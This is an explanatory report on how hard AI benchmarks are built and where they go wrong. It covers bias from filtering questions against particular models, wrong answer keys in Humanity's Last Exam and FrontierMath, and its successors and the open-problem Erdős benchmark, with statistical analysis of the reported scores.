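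The filters also favoured items that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each evaluation item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item qualified only if at least three agreed, so the lowest possible agreement was 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI set and 73.2% on the items that survived the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of these items were difficult but sound and how many were ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers, which a single right answer doesn't capture.

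They also looked at ANLI and at Bartolo and colleagues' questions, which people had written to fool a model. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the two ANLI rounds written to fool it, while most other models were near chance. Only two of the 18 models had served as filters for these datasets, so this evidence is weaker. A similar bias is still plausible, because writers who see a model's answers learn what it is bad at. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that they will converge on the kinds of reasoning that are hardest for that model.

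### Is the bias still there with current models?

Nobody seems to have repeated Phang and colleagues' experiment with the large language models of 2025 and 2026, and there is little evidence about them. AFLite is hard to use on the leading commercial models because their developers do not release the internal representations it needs. Benchmark developers can still filter items using a model's answers, as in the arithmetic above.

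The closest test is *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which examines legal multiple-choice questions that models can answer from the options alone. Filtering out such questions with one model did not stop a better model from guessing. GPT-5.6 still guessed the right option for 51.5% of the questions in a set that filtering had made unguessable for another model. Filtering also seemed to hurt models more when their blind guesses agreed more with the filter model's. This resembles the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for models related to the filter model, but the relationship is based on twelve data points and depends on one of them.

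*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect such a penalty. It compared 349 models and found that when two models both get an item wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they come from the same company or share an architecture. Each of these was associated with about 7 points more agreement. More accurate models also agree more in their errors, whoever made them. If they also tend to fail on the same items, which this finding doesn't show, filtering against one leading model would lower the scores of all of them, not just those in its family. The bias between the top developers' models could then be smaller than it was in 2021.

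*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, reports a check for a related bias. The benchmark includes only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer, which could inflate those families' safety scores. A comparison of 15 models from the five families with three models from other families showed no systematic effect. However, three is a small control group, and the result may not apply to adversarial filtering, which selects questions that models get wrong rather than ones they handle well.

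### Possible remedies

Filtering with several models from different developers should be fairer than filtering with one, as both Bartolo and colleagues and Phang and colleagues suggest, but much depends on how the models' results are combined. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) used three filter models to extend a test of social bias and kept a fourth model, ALBERT, out of the filtering. An item could stay if at least one of the three filters got it wrong. ALBERT's accuracy fell from the nineties to 68.9%, so the items were also harder for a model not used to select them, though ALBERT still scored highest of the four. ELECTRA, the filter that had also been weakest on the original test, scored only 33.8%. When one filter's error is enough to keep an item, the filter that makes the most errors has the most influence on the benchmark.

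A vote threshold spreads the influence more evenly among the filter models. *ExAct* (2025), a benchmark about expert commentary on videos, gave a set of models the five answer options without the video. It dropped an item if more than 20% of the models, the rate expected from guessing, picked the right option. Keeping only the items that every filter model fails would instead raise the share of items with bad answer keys, as the hand check of MMGist's unsolved items showed.

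Leaving the filter models out of the ranking removes the most obvious unfairness. But filters are usually among the best models of their day, as they were for Humanity's Last Exam, so the ranking would lack the models people most want to compare. A thorough exclusion would also leave out models closely related to the filters.

*FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of about 10,200 finance questions, has a neater solution. It classifies items as easy, medium or hard by the results of 17 models. To score a model on the hard items, it recomputes which items are hard using only the other 16 models, so a model's own answers don't affect which items it is scored on. This takes almost no extra work once all the results are in.

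This method has some weaknesses. Each model is tested on a slightly different set of hard items, and results from related models still affect which items are chosen. A model still benefits if its mistakes are unusual, because items count as hard when other models fail them. The set of hard items also depends on how the developers weight the panel. A plain average over the 17 models makes 1,347 items hard, while giving three groups of models equal weight makes 1,727 hard. Small panels also give imprecise estimates of difficulty. With the nine models in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), an item's estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 0.4 logits, enough to confuse an item that a model solves 60% of the time with one that it solves 50% of the time.

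None of these remedies fixes the answer key, and using another model to find faulty items can bias the benchmark toward easier ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable, using a Gemini model to flag faulty pairs. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten language models under test scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs did not change it. On one dataset, Gemini flagged 426 pairs, of which people had rejected only 85, and missed another 27 that people had rejected. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, but a developer who filters for hard items and then uses a model to remove faulty ones may also remove many valid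 hard items.

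## Humanity's Last Exam: accepting only questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from more than a hundred academic subjects. About two-fifths are mathematics. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, released it in January 2025 because the best models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. They accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. The main score is accuracy on the whole benchmark, which is already the hard part of a much larger pool of submissions.

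### How a question got in

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature* by CAIS, Scale and the people who wrote the questions, describes the process. For each question, contributors, who were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, also wrote a short answer that a program could check and a full solution. Text questions then went to six filter models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview), and questions with an image went to the first four.

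| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | over 70,000 |
| Questions that the models failed, sent to expert reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after the first review | about 6,000 |
| Public questions at first | 2,700 |
| Public questions since April 2025 | 2,500 |

Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports 2,700 questions and also mentions a private set of equal quality and difficulty. The first version of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reports 3,000 questions.

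If a question needed an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. Multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the final set, had a looser rule because models sometimes guess correctly. The *Nature* paper gives two versions of this rule. In one, at most one model may be right. In the other, the models must on average do worse than random guessing, which scores 20% when there are five options. With five options, the two versions differ only for questions with images, which were tested on four models. One right answer among four is 25%, which satisfies only the first version. One among the six models used for text-only questions is 17%, which satisfies both.

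Some leniency makes sense because models can guess correctly by chance. If six models guess independently among five options, all six miss only 26% of the time, so requiring all the models to fail would reject about three-quarters of the questions on which they are just guessing. Allowing one correct guess would accept 66% of those questions.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve the questions, and in a second round organisers and reviewers chose which to accept. The prizes were $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

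The filter models still got some of the accepted questions right, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for o1, partly because a model's answer can change from one attempt to the next. CAIS and Scale decided not to keep filtering until these scores reached zero. They warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Comparing the filter models with other models is also risky, because the questions were selected for being ones the filter models got wrong, which lowers those models' scores.

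The organisers reduced the set to 2,500 questions after a public search for errors, which offered rewards for reporting them and ended in March 2025. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. According to Scale Labs, models scored about the same before and after these changes.

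### Why selecting for failure collects wrong answer keys

Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that nearly all of these pass the filter because a correct answer to them gets no credit. Sound questions pass only if they really are too hard for the models. If w is the share of submissions with wrong keys and q is the share of sound questions that pass, then the share of accepted questions with wrong keys is

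w / (w + (1 − w)q)

The following figures are an illustration and not an estimate for HLE.

| Sound questions that pass | Wrong keys among accepted questions, if 5% of submissions have them | The same, if 1% of submissions have them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 34% | 9% |
| 2% | 72% | 34% |

The problem gets worse as models improve. Better models solve more of the sound questions, so q falls, but they are as likely as weaker models to be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Checking the keys before filtering greatly reduces the problem, as the last column shows.

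By HLE's own counts, about 19% of the 70,000 attempts got past the models. If 5% of all attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those got past, they would make up roughly 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. With a 3% error rate, the share would be roughly 16%. The true share at that stage could be higher or lower, partly because some attempts may be versions of the same question. The organisers encouraged contributors to alter questions that models had answered correctly by faulty reasoning.

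Human review can remove wrong answer keys, but many of the questions are so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. Reviewers mainly checked whether the question followed the guidelines. A subtle mistake by an expert could therefore get past both the models and the reviewers.

### What the audits found

Before release, CAIS and Scale hired students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions from scratch. The organisers discussed each suspected error with the students and the question's author until they agreed. They used the results to find common faults, such as answers that depended on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar questions throughout the benchmark. They then audited another 200 questions. They finally estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set, with a margin of error, given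 the sample size, of about 5 points either way.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, published a much higher figure for biology and chemistry. It combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research or were misleading in light of it, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article adds that HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

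CAIS and Scale responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as faulty. They give several reasons for preferring the lower figure. One reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which an outsider can't look up. And some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers had looked for the best answer overall.

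The first and last of these are good reasons not to trust a single reviewer. The argument about unpublished experiments is weaker. If only the author can confirm an answer, the answer may well be right, but a model that gives a different one hasn't clearly made a mistake. Including the author's rebuttal could also bias the process in favor of the answer key. In any case, 18% is a lot of disputed answers for a benchmark on which the top models are often a few points apart.

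HLE's physics questions have similar flaws. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' solutions to physics problems, selected 99 text questions from HLE that need several steps of reasoning and an exact answer. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them. The researchers later dropped 11 questions while marking the solutions, some because they were ill-posed or contradicted themselves.

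Such errors lower scores and narrow the gaps between them. If all of the disputed 15.4% of questions had wrong answer keys and models got no credit on them, a perfect model would score about 85%, and a 10-point gap on the other questions would shrink to 8.5 points overall. A model can occasionally match a wrong key, though, by making the question writer's mistake or by having seen the answer.

### Repairing the answers

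In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tried to check and repair the whole benchmark. They used outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and their own reviewers made the final decision. They approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Some of the other 1,832 questions may be sound, because the team approved a question only if it had evidence that both the wording and the answer were sound. Its reviewers usually could not decide about questions in engineering and the humanities. Some revisions concern only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score.

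The original answer to one revised question is at least arguable. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having another model draft text for it to accept or reject. It asked what share of the drafts the model should be expected to accept if both models are the same. The original answer was less than 100%, because different hardware operations round numbers slightly differently. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has tested this might defend the original.

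The team also tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, original version | Changed questions, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
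| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most models, the gain on the full set is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about a quarter of text-only HLE. The share of questions with wrong answers should be smaller, since some changes only fix notation, though some of the uncertain questions may be wrong too.

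The ranking on the full set did not change, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from well behind to slightly ahead. So the faulty questions had exaggerated the difference between these two models.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original answer key on about a fifth of the changed questions. Many of these questions may have had only minor faults. But HLE's answers have been public since January 2025, so the models could have memorized some of the matching answers.

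The repairs may also have raised scores too much. Models proposed some of the corrections, and an expert may accept an answer more readily after seeing that a model gave it. Alibaba makes two of the models compared, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

The corrections also affect the claim that models are severely overconfident on HLE, which large calibration errors seemed to show. HLE's developers ask each model how confident it is in its answer, and the calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revisions. Some of its apparent overconfidence must have been justified confidence in correct answers that the original key marked as incorrect. Errors in the key can't explain away the earliest results,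 in which GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89 and an accuracy of 2.7%.

Some researchers now use only the 668 approved questions, which makes the benchmark much smaller. *ODSA* (2026), a paper on improving answers by using more computation on each question, removed questions with images, which left 575, and tested on a sample of 50. A score of 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of 7 points. A sample that small is enough to compare methods with large effects, but not to separate two models that are a few points apart.

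### The rise from 8% to 55%

HLE's developers expected scores to climb. In Scale AI's launch announcement, the creator of the MATH benchmark recalled that its top score had risen from under 10% to over 90% in about three years.

On HLE, o1 scored 8.0% when the benchmark came out. The *Nature* paper, accepted in November 2025, lists GPT-5 at 25.3%. By 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Scale's leaderboard with 46.4%, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. In late November 2026, the leaderboard's top score was 54.8%. These scores are reasonably comparable because they come from the same public questions and a similar procedure, in which the model o3-mini compares each answer with the answer key.

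Other published HLE scores were often obtained under different settings. Zhai and colleagues left out the questions with images and averaged five attempts. Some developers let their models search the web or run programs, which Scale's leaderboard does not allow. Zoom created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly for that reason, citing "widespread confusion" about which result is the best. A model with web access might also find HLE's published answers, so a higher score with tools is hard to interpret without a record of what the model looked up.

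Even when models are tested without tools, some of the rise in scores could come from leaked answers or practice on similar questions. The *Nature* paper lists models released after HLE separately for this reason. The private set was meant to measure this effect, but Scale's page reports no scores on it. Publishing public and private scores for the same models would be the obvious check on how much of the progress is real.

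HLE separates strong models much better now than at its launch in January 2025, when nearly every score was in single digits, close to the floor. In late November 2026, the best model was 8 points ahead of the runner-up, which scored 46.5%, and each score had a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. Scale ranks one model above another only if their intervals don't overlap, so four models with scores between 44.3% and 46.4% tie with the runner-up for second place. This rule is stricter than necessary, because it requires a gap of about 3.9 points, while the usual test for the difference between two independent scores requires about 2.8.

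*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* examined 29 models and concluded that this subset might have limited ability to distinguish among the strongest models. It also found that a question's subject explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. A separate score for chemistry or physics may therefore reflect little beyond general ability and noise, at least on the multiple-choice questions.

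### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

CAIS and Scale have since made two successors. One of them, HLE-Rolling, is a regularly updated version for researchers to move to once models reach the noise ceiling, the highest score that the faulty answer key allows. Scale Labs dates the current version to 17 September 2026. The developers spent a year correcting it with internal checks and outside experts, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. The announcement does not include the number of replacements or a definition of "easy".

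These two kinds of change push scores in opposite directions. As a hypothetical example, if the developers fix the answer keys of 100 questions in a 2,500-question benchmark and a model gains credit for 60 of them, its score rises by 2.4 points. If they also replace 100 questions that the model solves 95% of the time with 100 that it solves 20% of the time, its score falls by 3 points, for a net drop of 0.6 points with no change in the model. A model's score on HLE-Rolling therefore can't show progress since the original HLE unless someone runs the same model on both or reports the unchanged questions separately.

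The replacements also bring back the problem of wrong answer keys, possibly in a worse form. If developers look for questions that the models of 2026 fail, few sound questions will qualify, as in the bottom row of the illustration above, so careful checking is more important than it was in 2024. Moving questions out of the held-out set also leaves fewer for detecting leaks.

HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond in its composite index. Neither its announcement nor Scale's leaderboard page explains how CAIS and Scale chose the questions.

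The selection method affects what the score means. If the developers chose the questions with the most reliable answers, scores should be higher than on the original benchmark even if the questions are no easier. If they chose questions that recent models failed, scores should be lower, especially for those models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, 13 points above the best score on Scale's leaderboard for the original HLE. Without a model tested on both with the same settings, we can't conclude from that difference that models have improved or that Diamond is easier.

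Comparisons within HLE-Diamond are safer.

| Model | Whole | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

The 4-point lead on the whole set comes entirely from the knowledge questions. If the two models' results are independent, that lead is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 8-point lead on knowledge is about 2.5 standard errors, so the 500 knowledge questions provide stronger evidence of a difference than all 1,000 questions. Picking the half with the larger lead after seeing the results carries some risk, because the larger of two gaps is more likely to be a fluke. Publishing both halves every time avoids this. It also allows for the possibility that the reasoning questions, on which both models already score 78%, will saturate first.

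## FrontierMath: adding a harder tier, then unsolved problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve. FrontierMath relies on the level of the mathematics for its difficulty, whereas Humanity's Last Exam used models' failures to decide which questions were hard. As models got better at the problems, Epoch added a tier of research-level problems and later a separate benchmark of unsolved problems.

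At the launch in November 2024, none of the six leading models tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 2%, according to a summary on downes.ca. A month later OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for its new model o3, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. Epoch was not involved in that test, which may have used a different set of problems and more computation.

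### How the tiers work

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch gathered the Tier 4 problems in a separate project in 2025. It asked mathematicians to prepare problems that test a technique from their own research, then brought several dozen of the mathematicians together for two days to finish the set, according to Epoch's website for the event.

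A model can run Python code while working on a problem, and it submits its answer as a short Python function that a program marks right or wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Ten of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and two in Tier 4 are public, and the published scores cover only the private ones.

Epoch reports one score for Tiers 1 to 3 and another for Tier 4, so older scores stayed comparable with newer ones when Tier 4 was added. Separate scores also make progress on the hardest problems easier to see. The 48 private Tier 4 problems would have made up only 14% of a pooled score, so a 10-point gain on them would have raised the pooled score by 1.4 points. Our World in Data charts only Tiers 1 to 3, while OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives a score only for Tier 4.

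In July 2025 the best model on Tier 4, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved three of the 48 problems (6.3%), and most leading models solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in all (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). Part of the later rise in scores may come from longer attempts, because in November 2025 Epoch began letting models process up to ten times as much text per problem.

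Tier 4 was clearly harder at first, but the difference between the tiers later disappeared.

| Model | Version of FrontierMath | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Difference in points | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 38% | 19% | 19 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% | 12 | 7.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% | −1 | 5.5 |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and are based on the corrected problems in version 2. With a standard error of 5.5 points, Tier 4 could still be somewhat harder for this model. But labels based on human difficulty no longer predicted much about which problems it would fail.

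### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owns the 300 original FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI can see nearly all the solutions, but for a holdout set of 50 it was to receive the problems without the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and did so only around the announcement of o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

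A developer that has the answers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model that had learned the answers should do better on the problems whose solutions its developer has than on the holdout set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. By then OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4.

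| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

On Tiers 1 to 3, the model did better on the problems OpenAI could access than on those held back from it, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. With so few held-back problems, an advantage would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. On Tier 4, the model did much better on the held-back problems. That difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.07 in an exact test), or the held-back problems may be easier. The Tier 4 results show no sign that OpenAI's access helped, though this check could miss a moderate effect.

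### Errors in 42% of the problems

In January 2026 Epoch found the first faults in Tier 4, which affected two problems. On one, the grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. The other was wrongly stated, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved the corrected version. Each problem was worth 2.1 points, so fixing both could raise a model's score by 4.2.

In May, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the counts.

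| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |
| Private problems left | 285 | 41 |

Tier 4 had errors about as often as the easier tiers, but its errors were harder to repair. Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the other tiers. A plausible reason is that a research-level problem often depends on one specialised argument, and if that argument fails, there may be no similar problem with a known answer.

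GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% to 73% with the new version, while the ranking of the models changed little. If those figures are right, GPT-5.5 went from solving about 17 of 48 problems to 30 of 41. Even if all seven removed problems were ones it had failed, removing them would only raise its score from 35% to 41%. The twelve corrected problems could add at most twelve solutions, which would bring the score to 71%. At least one of the extra solutions must therefore come from something else, such as ordinary variation between runs.

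The errors also change how to interpret earlier claims about the limits of AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* described 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average, and 46% were solved in at least one run. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the first to 1.5 for the last, so more attempts seemed unlikely to help much. All the models tested had together solved 57%, and the later audit found that only about 57% of the problems in those tiers had been free of errors. The match is partly a coincidence, since some errors may not have affected the answer. Still, errors in the answer key probably explain why some of the problems seemed beyond the models' reach.

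Two things should have protected FrontierMath from errors. Experts wrote and vetted the problems, and wrong answer keys did not help problems get past a panel of models, as they did with Humanity's Last Exam. However, checking a solution properly can take a specialist days, and few people are qualified to do it. Secrecy probably made errors even harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faults in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions are public, but Epoch cannot show the problems OpenAI owns to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. The corrected version came out more than a year and a half after the launch. By then, AI was good enough to help with the checking and to solve most of the problems.

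If many answer keys in a hard subset are wrong, the scores on it are wrong too, even if the ranking of models doesn't change. The models may still be in roughly the right order because they all lose credit on the same problems, but people quote the score itself as evidence of how far AI is from doing research mathematics.

### What 41 problems can show

Version 2 left Tier 4 with 41 private problems. A score of 76% on them (31 problems) has a standard error of

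√(0.76 × 0.24 / 41) = 6.7 percentage points

The 95% interval for Claude Fable 5's Tier 4 score runs from about 63% to 89%. The same score on the 285 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3 has a standard error of 2.5 points. The two sets were about equally hard for the model, so Tier 4 was only a smaller and less precise test of it.

The Decoder's headline put Claude Fable 5 13 points ahead of GPT-5.5. On Tier 4's 41 problems, Fable 5's 88% is 36 solutions and GPT-5.5's 75% is about 31. If the results are independent, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors. A paired comparison helps a little, but the gap misses the usual 5% significance threshold even in the most favourable case, where Fable 5 solved everything GPT-5.5 solved and five more. If the models were equally good, each of those five problems would be equally likely to go to either model, and the chance of all five going to the same model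 is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. With one attempt per problem, a lead on Tier 4 must be at least six problems, or 14.6 points, to pass the threshold.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* declared Tier 4 saturated. The scores it lists fit a test of 41 problems.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
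| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

Astra solved four more problems than Claude Fable 5.1, too few for a statistically significant difference regardless of how much their sets of solved problems overlap. OpenAI also took each model's best score across several reasoning-length settings, which raises scores slightly. But Tier 4 clearly can't measure much further progress, because a better model could solve only one more problem than Astra. Astra soon solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

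Astra's score is also evidence that the audit left few wrong answer keys. A model is unlikely to match 40 of 41 keys if many are still wrong, unless it has seen them.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI had already begun to collect unsolved problems. Its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems had grown to 50 problems by July 2026, and AI had solved three, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Each requires an answer that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems in mathematics require a general proof, so they don't fit this format. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 have no solution of the required kind.

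FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch released on 1 September 2026, uses formal proofs instead. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. Of the 652 still open, Bloom picked the 68 that seemed most difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this selection a "very personal and subjective judgement".

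Each problem is a statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model must prove or disprove the statement. A program then checks that the proof is of exactly the right statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, and is valid at every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

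This design avoids two of the problems with Tier 4. No solution existed in August 2026, so no model could have learned one in training before then, and there is no human-written answer that might be wrong. The Lean statements can still contain mistakes. Google's Formal Conjectures project supplied 50 of the statements, and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that some errors may remain.

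Unsolved problems can also show whether AI adds to mathematical knowledge, which problems with known answers can't. But their difficulty is hard to judge in advance. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, problem 548 in Bloom's catalogue, is that any graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size. GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture, which had been open since 1962, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". A Tier 4 problem may also have been easier than its author intended, because GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have avoided much of the work by finding a 2011 preprint that the author didn't know about.

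A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have had no useful idea or may have found an argument that was too much work to write in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, its ordinary proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used.

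### From the ceiling to the floor

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 Erdős problems, or 3%. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none, and neither did OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These four models scored from about 75% to 88% on Tier 4, but they can't be ranked on the Erdős problems because they all scored zero, which is an example of the floor effect.

The usual formula gives a score of zero a standard error of zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. A model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero on another 68 problems of the same kind about 13% of the time. A result of two solved against none is weak evidence about which model would solve more problems like these.

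Repeated attempts say more about the two solved problems. Epoch ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it eventually solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
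| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its two official successes were not lucky. The other three show how much the score depends on the budget. Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run, but Epoch had calculated the cost using the prices of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's real prices the attempt cost $405, which was over the spending limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. A higher limit would have raised the score, but extra spending has raised it only slightly. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, and 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems solved none of them.

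A single proof could also add 4.4 points to a model's score, more than Astra's total. Three of the 68 statements concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate item, so proving one would disprove the other two.

Few of the Tier 4 and Erdős problems are ones that Astra solves about half the time. By the item information formula, assuming equal discrimination, the 41 Tier 4 problems and 68 Erdős problems together provide about as much information on Astra's ability as 12 problems it has an even chance of solving. A set of hard but solvable problems, between the two in difficulty, would be more useful for comparing the next few models. Epoch can still compare them with its capabilities index, which combines many tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6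 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on the mathematics version of that index.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Such solutions don't count towards any model's score, because Epoch does not control how much computation or human help went into them.

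They do affect later comparisons, since future models may have the published proofs in their training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. Dropping all 17 would leave 51. Astra's official score on those 51 is zero, because both problems it solved are among the 17. Like a filter model, Astra would have its successes removed from the test, and the comparison would favour any newer model that solved even one of the remaining problems.

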